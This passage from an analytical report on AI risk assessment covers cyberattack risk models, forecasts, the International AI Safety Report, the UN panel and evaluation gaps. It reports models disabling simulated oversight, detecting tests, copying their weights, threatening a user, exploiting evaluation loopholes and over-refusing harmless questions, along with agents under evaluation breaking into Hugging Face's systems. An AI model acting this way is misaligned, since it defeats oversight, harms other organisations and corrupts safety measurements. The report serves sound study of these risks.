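| Chance of step 3, after step 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | × 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.04 | 0.09 | × 2.25 |
| Harm per success | $50m | $50m | none |
| Expected harm a year | $20m | $67.5m | × 3.4 |

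Expected harm more than triples, although the only other figure in the table that rises by more than half is the combined chance of success. The increase is the product of three factors of 1.5: one from extra attempts, one from the first two steps together, and one from the third step. A company that tested only whether its model helps with the third step would miss most of the increase.

Losses vary widely from year to year, which the yearly average doesn't show. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, without AI and 1 − 0.91¹⁵, or about 76%, with it. Without AI, about two years in three would have no losses, and the rest would have losses of at least $50 million.

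Errors multiply just as the improvements do. Suppose the five estimates in the "With AI" column (attempts, three steps and harm) could each be wrong by a factor of 1.5. If all five are too low, the true figure is about $513 million a year, which is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times the estimate. If all five are too high, it is about $9 million. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical combined error is a factor of 1.5^√5, or about 2.5. A modeller who wrongly assumes independence will therefore report far too narrow a range, much as the Lewis group found in 1978.

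Some errors change the estimated totals without changing the comparison between them. If the modeller has overstated the harm per success threefold, both dollar figures are three times too high, but AI still raises the expected harm by a factor of 3.4.

A different problem is that multiplying average probabilities understates the risk when steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of the targets have weak defences, and the three steps work against them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The other half have strong defences, and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, as in the table. But attempts succeed 36% of the time against weak targets and 0.6% of the time against strong ones, or 18.3% overall. Expected harm is then about $137 million a year, twice the figure from multiplying the averages.

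Asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, as SaferAI's team does, can prevent this mistake as long as the experts really do adjust their answers. An attacker who has completed the first step is probably facing a weak target, so the chance of completing the second is 0.65, and the chance of then completing the third is about 0.47. Multiplying these figures by the 0.6 chance of completing the first step gives the correct 18.3%.

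But the method doesn't capture every connection. Easier attacks should attract more attackers, yet SaferAI's models don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very useful to attackers (20 attempts, each with a 15% chance of success) or not very useful (10 attempts, each with a 3% chance). The averages are again 15 attempts and 9%, but the expected harm is $82.5 million instead of $67.5 million. Modelling all such links quickly becomes impractical, because five quantities have 10 pairs that might be connected and ten quantities have 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence even though this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection.

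A reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* raised the related objection that profitable attacks might multiply rapidly and that defenders who were losing money would respond. The reply accepted this but doubted that asking experts directly for the total would work better, since they would have to track all of these reactions in their heads. Experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently, which is a good reason to estimate risk in small steps, but the resulting estimate still leaves out how attackers and defenders would react.

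### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the six steps to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It links the scenarios to two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. It required 50 sets of estimates from each person, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. To cover all nine scenarios, the team asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

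For each scenario, the team compared three levels of AI: almost none, the best available in 2025, and a hypothetical system that could do the hardest tasks selected from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best systems of 2025 completed 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% of those on BountyBench.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of 2025 than without AI, and phishing by amateurs had the largest proportional increase. Damage was significantly higher still with the hypothetical system. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single one of the four quantities (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate and damage) accounted for most of the increase across scenarios, although attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. This supports modelling all four, because a study of success rates alone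 would miss much of the effect.

The two exceptions are espionage by top-level states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where expected damage in the models was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would mislead such skilled attackers or get in their way. That is possible, but part of the decrease came from the ranges the simulated experts gave, which were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same, as with the PERT distribution above. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces the danger.

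The human specialists' answers allow a partial check on the simulated ones. The two groups' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its inputs, and the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates of AI's effect, may therefore be too low.

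Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They publish them so that specialists can dispute specific estimates, which is a reasonable use for a first attempt whether or not experts can give reliable probabilities. In its methodology paper, SaferAI expects the method to extend to biological weapons and loss of control, but *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that the team has since taken a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

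### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

SaferAI's models estimate the damage from particular kinds of attack. A regulator may instead want to know whether AI has changed the overall threat so much that the regulator must step in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes answering this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain factors in which arrows show which factors influence which others. Jackson and colleagues would use the network to estimate the probability that AI has crossed a threshold, whereas SaferAI uses such networks mainly to combine the steps of an attack.

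Their sample threshold covers AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defences can cope, or that rapidly or dramatically shifts the threat landscape. For phishing, the factors include how believable the messages are, who the attackers are, how many messages defences catch, and how quickly defenders adapt. The network's final factor could have four states: low, medium, high and intolerable.

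The advantage of a network is that a new piece of evidence changes every estimate connected to it. In an invented example, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can write expert-level phishing messages. The risk has a 40% chance of being intolerable if it can and a 5% chance if it can't, which gives an overall probability of

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5%

The model then passes a test that 90% of models with this ability pass, along with 20% of models without it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability rises to

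(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

and the probability that the risk is intolerable rises to about 28%. A capability threshold would treat the test as a simple pass or fail. The network takes into account that the test might be wrong and that the ability might not lead to harm. The analyst can also change one factor at a time to see which defence lowers the risk most.

Engineers have used Bayesian networks to analyze ship collisions and accidents that trigger further accidents at chemical plants, two areas where data are also scarce. But the networks have serious limits. A factor with five inputs, each with four possible states, needs a set of probabilities for each of 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and most would have to come from experts. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

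A network also can't determine how much risk is too much. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI developers, links catastrophic risk to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That defines how bad the event must be, but somebody still has to decide whether a 28% probability of intolerable risk is acceptable, or whether the limit should be 10% or 1%. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a decision for society that statistics can't settle.

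### Broad bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, think that exact probabilities imply too much precision when there is little or no history to learn from. They ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in bands that may each span a factor of ten. Their scale has ten levels of risk, and its severity levels run from marginal harm to global catastrophe.

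The likelihood comes from a short formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If an assessor puts the three steps of a scenario at 50%, 10% and 1%, multiplying them gives a risk of 1 in 2,000, which is in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Changing the last figure to 0.5% or 1.5% leaves the result in that band, so two assessors can disagree somewhat about the figures and still place the risk in the same band.

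The bands save time, which Wisakanto and colleagues use to cover more dangers. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached the highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They look for harm from incompetence as well as from skill, for example from an AI agent that plans well but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan. SaferAI's attack models would miss such accidents because they begin with a person who wants to cause harm.

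Wisakanto and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This argument is persuasive for a first survey of a new system, when the worst mistake would be to overlook a danger completely. Bands are less useful for tracking change. In the toy model, AI raises expected harm from $20 million to $67.5 million a year, but a report using a band from $10 million to $100 million would show no change.

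### Asking for the risk if AI passes a test

A third option is to leave out the steps and ask experts for the final probability if AI has reached a certain level. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how that probability would change with various AI capabilities and safeguards.

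The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, a constant risk of 0.3% a year adds up to about 3%, while 1.5% a year adds up to about 14%. In a single year, the difference of 1.2 percentage points corresponds to at least 1,200 expected deaths.

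The forecast is much more useful than a general opinion about AI and biological weapons because it is conditional on a model passing a test. Experts don't have to predict how fast AI will improve, because a developer can run the test to see whether a model passes. If one does, a government already has the experts' estimate of the extra risk and can compare it with the cost of safeguards.

But part of the fivefold increase may come from something other than AI helping attackers. If AI matches top virologists by 2028, other things will probably have changed too, such as the number of people who work with dangerous viruses or the quality of vaccines. An expert who takes these changes into account is estimating the risk in a world where AI has the capability, which can differ from the risk the capability adds. Experts may also disagree in ways the final number doesn't show. Two people may both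 answer 1.5% when one expects many more attempts and the other a higher success rate, and they would want different safeguards.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a similar question about people's performance in a laboratory. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts linked to a randomised trial by Active Site, which tested how access to AI affects practical laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that a large human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made people five times as successful. They evidently expected laboratory skill to be only one of the obstacles to causing an outbreak. On their estimate, a company that reported the fivefold uplift as a fivefold rise in risk would exaggerate the risk by a factor of 2.5.

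## How the international expert reports combine the two

Few ministries have the staff to weigh METR's trend lines against the OECD's scenarios and SaferAI's risk models. Two groups of experts do much of that work for them, one through the *International AI Safety Report* and the other through the UN's scientific panel. Both start from measurements of what AI systems can do and then reason about what might follow. They differ in who has final approval of the text and in how clearly they distinguish the measurements from the reasoning based on them.

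### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. Their drafts go to outside specialists and then to a wider group of reviewers, which for the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and civil society organisations. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations also comments. The report lists China among the nominators but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

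The advisory panel gives only technical feedback. A government's nominee can object to a sentence, but the writers decide whether to change it. In contrast, governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)'s summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the result but also lets them dispute every phrase.

The contributors to the AI report disagree sharply. Its senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology". Some contributors come from organisations whose work the report draws on, including Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who belongs to the writing group, and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who led a chapter. Such a varied group will tend to state a range of views instead of choosing one, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily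 represent any individual contributor's opinion.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't have to say which future a government should prepare for. It comes close to a recommendation only once, when it describes the uncertainty about AI in 2030 and then calls contingency planning across multiple scenarios "essential".

### How the treatment of the future changed

The interim report of May 2024 said that experts disagreed on whether AI capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The first full edition, in January 2025, kept these three rates and added that the available evidence supported each of them. Neither edition described in any detail what an AI system would be able to do after a few years of "rapid" progress, so a reader in 2027 would have trouble telling which rate had occurred.

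The January edition was partly out of date when it appeared. OpenAI had announced test results for its o3 model after the writers finished, and Bengio added a note saying the results could have profound implications for AI risks. The field was moving too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November.

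For the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the OECD and numerical forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They also narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. This makes scenarios more important to the report, since emerging risks have the shortest record of actual harm.

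The range of possible futures arguably got wider over these two years, because the 2026 edition adds a future in which progress stops altogether. But each future now comes with a description of what AI can do in 2030, which readers can compare with the AI that exists that year.

### From test scores to the year 2030

The 2026 edition begins with measured capabilities. The best systems scored above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They were still bad at counting objects in a picture, and a pop-up advert could derail an AI agent's task. In software, they had a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person a little over two hours, and an 80% success rate on tasks that would take about 25 to 30 minutes. All of this evidence dates from before December 2025, and systems have improved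 a great deal since.

In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete" some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. "Reliably" here means an 80% success rate, which they later note is probably too low for AI to work unsupervised in many professional settings. A minister who reads only the first few pages would get a more impressive picture of AI than the main text gives.

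Among the inputs to AI progress, computing power for training the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the amount of training data about 2.5-fold. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of somewhere between two and six each year. Over four years, that becomes a reduction of between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold, and the difference matters greatly to a regulator who wants to know how soon a small company could train a dangerous model.

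Even a simple extrapolation of inputs can produce very different answers. According to the key points of the chapter on 2030, computing power for the largest models could grow 125-fold by then, but a few paragraphs later the figure is roughly 3,000-fold. Both come from the same growth rate of fivefold a year, apparently applied over three years in the first case (5³ = 125) and five in the second (5⁵ = 3,125). The chapter doesn't explain the difference.

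Bengio and colleagues make their extrapolations conditional on current trends. If the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, they write, AI will complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. They add that the tasks are tidier than real work and that nobody knows how well the trend carries over to fields with less training data. They also point out that increasing a model's inputs may not make it correspondingly more useful. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 although the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

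In the chapter, only the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and an earlier pilot study put probabilities on future capabilities. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. Forecasters in the pilot study estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong forecasting record. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18%, presumably from the 8%, when they assumed that AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.

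That last figure shows how the two methods can work together. METR can measure how long a research project AI can handle, and the forecast gives the chance of something METR can't measure. A reader who doesn't trust the 18% can still learn from the comparison that the forecasters thought automated research would roughly double the chance of a dramatic acceleration.

The Safety Report presents the OECD's four scenarios last and gives no probabilities for them. It calls all four plausible and reports little consensus on which is most likely. It omits that the OECD's own experts leaned towards the two middle scenarios, so a government that read only this report would have less reason to treat those two as the centre of expert opinion.

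### Loss of control

The chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk doesn't imply it is likely, severe or in need of a policy response. The kind of evidence varies greatly between risks. For AI-generated sexual images, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of harm that has already happened, in which 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made such images of them. Loss of control has no such record, so it shows most clearly how the report connects test results to a catastrophe.

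Bengio and colleagues write that a loss of human control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them to undermine that control, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. There is less evidence for each condition than for the one before it.

| Condition | What researchers had observed | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | In tests, models disabled simulated oversight, noticed that they were being tested, and in one study copied what they took to be their own weights to new servers | Whether a system could combine such abilities for long periods while people tried to stop it |
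| Propensity | An agent trained to collect a coin went to the coin's old position after researchers moved it, and an early chatbot threatened a user | Whether more capable systems would pursue unintended goals by undermining control |
| Environment | Companies face commercial pressure to deploy early and spend less on safeguards | How much access future systems will get to power grids, banks or cloud computing |

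The UK AI Security Institute tested the parts of self-replication separately, and models did well at obtaining computing power but unevenly on the rest. Other tests showed that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that loss of control would take several abilities used together over a long time in the real world, which was "beyond current systems". They add that the relevant abilities are improving and that nobody knows when they will become dangerous. The capability evidence ends there, and the rest of the argument concerns systems that nobody has built.

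Some experts believe that human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the abilities to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues report both views and give no probability for either outcome.

Their three conditions resemble the factors in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula for misuse, but have no numbers attached. Bengio and colleagues rightly list the lack of detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimates among the main gaps in the evidence. Without these, a government learns what would have to go wrong, but not which condition would be easiest to prevent.

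The report already had the OECD's scenarios and could have used them in its section on loss of control. In "Progress Stalls", AI in 2030 still can't stay coherent over long and complex tasks, so the capability condition would probably still not be met. In "Progress Accelerates", AI works autonomously towards broad strategic goals and revises them as circumstances change. The capability condition would then be much closer to being met, and safety would depend mostly on the other two conditions. Assessing the risk in each scenario would not require probabilities, and it would show policymakers which safeguards they need only if progress continues and which they need in any case.

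### The UN panel's preliminary report

The UN panel had much less time. Its members first met in March 2026 and published in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The General Assembly had appointed them from over 2,600 applicants, according to the panel's FAQ, choosing no more than two of any nationality. They must disclose conflicts of interest and serve as individuals, and the UN has no power to review or approve their findings. The panel covers a much wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including agriculture, education and children's rights, but its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

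According to the United Nations report, its text needs the "broad consensus" of the panel's forty members, but no member is expected to endorse every point. This lets the panel publish quickly, since one objector can't block a paragraph. However, readers can't tell a finding that all forty members accept from one that ten of them would have deleted.

The panel's trend data are more recent than those in the February report and suggest faster progress. The best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% in January 2025 to 88%, passing the level that the Safety Report's forecasters had given a 50% chance of being reached by 2030. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. According to a chart adapted from Epoch AI, METR's time horizon has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months over the longer run.

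If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, the February report's 30-minute horizon would reach about 58 hours after four years at the report's seven-month doubling time, or about 690 hours at a doubling time of 4.6 months. The two reports came out five months apart and used measurements from the same organisation.

The panel relies heavily on benchmarks but gives good reasons to distrust them. Models may have memorised the answers or may notice that they are being tested, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests. The best models are close to that on GPQA, at about 95%. The panel is less careful about AI's ability to do research. It cites a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on two-hour tasks but did worse on eight-hour ones, and argues that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" because models have improved since. But a test with clear goals and automatic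 scoring can also overstate how well AI does research in a real laboratory, so the results can be too high as a measure of that ability even if newer models would score better on the test.

The same part of the report moves from a measurement to a scenario within a few lines. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. The panel says this creates a feedback loop that some forecasters expect to speed up AI progress, which would make loss of control more likely. Each step is reasonable, but only the 75% figure comes from data. Bengio and colleagues treated the same loop as an open question and noted that large experiments and vague goals could slow it.

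The panel sketches the future in three stages:

- In the short term, developers build larger models, people widely adopt reasoning models, and early AI agents handle real tasks.
- In the medium term, AI gains "world models" that let it reason about causes, agents work in networks, and AI merges with robotics. Interpretability tools mature and governments establish frameworks for AI.
- In the long term, agents organise and improve themselves, progress accelerates exponentially, and AI becomes an economic actor and converges with quantum computing and biotechnology.

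The stages have no dates or probabilities, so no observation could prove the sketch wrong. Part of the short-term stage had already happened, since Bengio and colleagues described reasoning systems as mainstream in February. The medium-term stage mixes predictions with hopes, because the trend data give no reason to expect that governance will be ready at the same time as networks of AI agents. Above all, the sketch has only one path. The panel mentions shortages of energy and good data but describes no future in which they halt progress. The OECD's four scenarios are much more useful for planning because they allow for that possibility.

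The panel does better on the economy, where it reports a survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters estimated how much AI would add to US productivity growth. The economists' median was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% in a scenario of rapid AI progress. The survey combines a futures scenario with expert elicitation. Surprisingly, most of the disagreement was within scenarios rather than between them. Economists who assumed rapid progress could still differ widely because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI. If the same is true of catastrophic risks, better forecasts of AI capabilities would resolve less of the disagreement than many people expect.

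### What an incident showed and what could follow

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, released on 21 September. According to the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief discusses what the incident shows separately from how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in the future with more capable agents.

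This guards against treating a single break-in as proof that a catastrophe is coming, and against concluding that people will always be able to stop the agents because they did so in this case. The panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

An incident can prove that something is possible, while a laboratory test can only suggest it. But an incident is much weaker evidence of how often it will happen. One break-in during a hundred similar evaluations would be alarming, while one in ten million would be a different kind of problem, so estimating the rate requires knowing how many evaluations were run.

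In a February report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. In September, Bengio said as the panel's co-chair that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are the same three conditions as in the February report, so he can seem to have reversed his position.

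Most of the apparent conflict comes from how the two documents define loss of control. In the February report, it means that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The panel's brief uses the term for any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Agents that broke into another company before anyone stopped them could meet the brief's definition, but they don't meet the February report's. The report's statement about severe loss of control could therefore still have been true in September.

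In February, the evidence for the most worrying behaviour came from laboratory experiments, and models that behaved this way usually failed in basic ways or got caught. By September, however, agents had caused a real security breach at another organisation while still under evaluation, so the case falls somewhere between a test and ordinary use. It is stronger evidence than a simulation, though it doesn't show that an AI system could keep going for weeks against determined opposition.

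In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's account of the incident. They argue that the panel mainly presents a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of model alignment. They also question why the panel chose this case and object to the panel's lack of transparency. In their view, the emphasis on losing control of AI draws attention away from established rules on corporate liability.

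The panel did acknowledge the more ordinary explanation. Its announcement says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected, before turning to the graver concern that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Still, Tucker and colleagues have identified a weakness in the method. Separating the past from the future works only if the account of the past also separates what happened from why it happened. The agents did enter another company's systems, but the claim that they had a misaligned goal is an interpretation, and the panel counts it among the things the incident showed. The announcement is also incautious in saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling".

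### Would the climate panel's vocabulary help?

Both AI reports rely on words such as "plausible", "could" and "likely". Neither ties those words to numbers. The IPCC does, and its authors have used broadly the same scale for two decades:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
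| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also has a scale for confidence, from very low to very high. Authors judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then combine the two judgments. Confidence describes how well founded a statement is and is separate from likelihood, which describes how probable an outcome is. For example, someone can have high confidence that a fair coin is very unlikely to land heads twenty times in a row.

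The best argument for using these terms for AI is that they show when expert opinion changes. In 2001, the IPCC called it likely that most of the recent warming was due to greenhouse gases. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it judged it extremely likely (at least 95%) that human influence was the dominant cause. The AI Safety Report, by contrast, said in both 2025 and 2026 that current systems couldn't cause a loss of control and that experts disagreed widely about future ones, so a reader can't tell whether the experts had become more worried in between.

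Defined terms would also narrow what a cautious phrase can mean. Bengio and colleagues call both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration plausible, which would be true whether each had a 5% or a 45% chance. The central warning on the UN panel's *Preliminary Report* page is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, and it comes with no level of confidence. The report itself lists examples of subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as AI's effect on jobs and the misuse of biology. Loss of control isn't on that list, although the Safety Report says expert opinion about it varies greatly. A confidence scale would have required the panel to state how sure it was.

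The case against is strongest for the likelihood terms. Climate scientists can often base a probability on long records and many runs of physical models. Nobody has a comparable model of AI agents escaping control, so "unlikely" would mostly reflect the participants' opinions. Under a consensus rule, it might reflect only a range vague enough for forty people to accept. The numbers would also need constant revision. The IPCC takes roughly seven years to complete an assessment, while the UN panel had about three months.

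Readers may misunderstand terms such as "very likely". In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a much lower probability than it was supposed to. Printing the numbers next to the words helped. Writers can also misuse a scale. An independent review of the IPCC in 2010 found that authors had assigned high confidence to some vague statements with little evidence behind them.

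The label "low confidence" is particularly dangerous in reports on AI because a busy official could easily read it as "low risk", when it means that nobody knows how large the risk is. The label would be accurate for most statements about future loss of control, where evidence is limited and agreement is low, so the writers would have to state the possible severity next to it every time.

The AI reports could adopt the confidence scale without the likelihood scale. Bengio and colleagues already write that some risks have robust empirical evidence while others rest on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, so they have made much of the judgement the scale requires. Applying the confidence scale to each claim would show readers which claims rest on test results and which on scenarios. Likelihood terms make sense for narrower questions on which someone has properly elicited estimates, as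 the Forecasting Research Institute did for FrontierMath, and for those the report can give the number itself.

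## Does a measured capability predict harm?

The Safety Report and the UN panel both begin with test scores, so their conclusions about risk depend on how well those scores predict what happens outside the test. Researchers use the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of test results to predict reliably how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. People who measure capabilities and people who build scenarios disagree mostly about how large that gap is.

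People who rely on capability measurements expect harm to follow ability. If a model beats specialists on virology questions, novices who use it should soon do better in the laboratory, and attacks or accidents should eventually become more common. Risk modellers and scenario writers expect a much looser connection. Someone with perfect advice may still lack laboratory skill, a supplier or a motive, so capability scores could rise for years without any change in harm. Harm could then jump when the last obstacle disappears. They would also expect some harm from weak systems that people trust too much.

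Both sides accept that a model with no relevant ability can't help an attacker, which is the basis of the rule-out argument for capability thresholds. They disagree about what a high score means.

### Why test scores can be too high or too low

A model can score well because it saw the questions, or close copies of them, during training. To prevent this, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses 544 new questions that most people find easy and keeps 432 of them private. Familiarity still caused mistakes. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that made the question different, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

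AI agents also score higher on tidy tasks that can be checked automatically. A program can pass every automatic check in a test like METR's and still be too messy to use. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, the agents performed substantially worse.

Faulty answer keys can distort a score in either direction. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely checked physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had reference answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. A perfect physicist would therefore score about 84% on the 99 questions, and a model that scored much higher would probably have learned the answer key.

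Other faults make scores too low. Testers may give a model poor instructions, no tools, or too little computing time to reason. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four near-copies and counted how often a model got a whole set right on every try. Gemini 3.6 Flash did this for 8% of the sets with almost no time to reason and 45% with a lot. None of the models could search the web or run code, though they can in many real products. Jackson and colleagues want risk models to cover the whole AI system, including its tools and interface, because people don't use the model alone.

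Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer these harmless questions in 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its consistency score from 67% to 63%.

Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Exploiting a loophole makes a score too high, while a model that recognises a test may score below its real ability. A tester who sees a poor result therefore can't be sure whether the model lacks the ability or only behaves differently during tests, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

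Overestimating and underestimating a model's capability have different consequences, so the errors don't simply cancel out. A developer may add unnecessary safeguards if a score is too high, but may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs if the score is too low. Safety testers therefore aim for a model's best performance, so even a very good test will tend to overstate what an ordinary user achieves.

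### Best performance and dependable performance

Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, measured how far a model's best performance is from what it can do every time. They tested 18 models on 136 groups of four questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four of those answers, picked at random, were all correct is

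C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that is right five times out of six gets 5/15, or one third, although four tries would always include at least one correct answer. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Correct on a single try | At least 1 of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
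|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than seven points on a single try, but by 29 points when every answer has to be right. A buyer who compared only the usual single-try scores would think the two were nearly equal.

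GPT-6.2 Astra must fail repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the rest. If it had the same 97.8% chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), well below the 92.4% that Kelly and colleagues measured. Users would have trouble learning which questions to avoid, because among the best 12 models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. In most groups of four near-copies where one of these models made any mistake, it answered the other three questions correctly every time.

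The scores are weak evidence of how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People got 91% of the original questions right on a single try, which is below the best models, and nobody tested whether one person could get 16 out of 16.

The consequences of a mistake determine whether a model's best or its dependable performance matters more for harm. A criminal trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so one success in 16 may be enough. A hospital that uses AI to read charts needs every answer to be right, because mistakes can harm patients. A more reliable model could therefore cause fewer accidents while making it easier for an attacker to leave an AI agent working unattended, and one score can't predict both effects.

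### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether biology scores predict practical ability. The study took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

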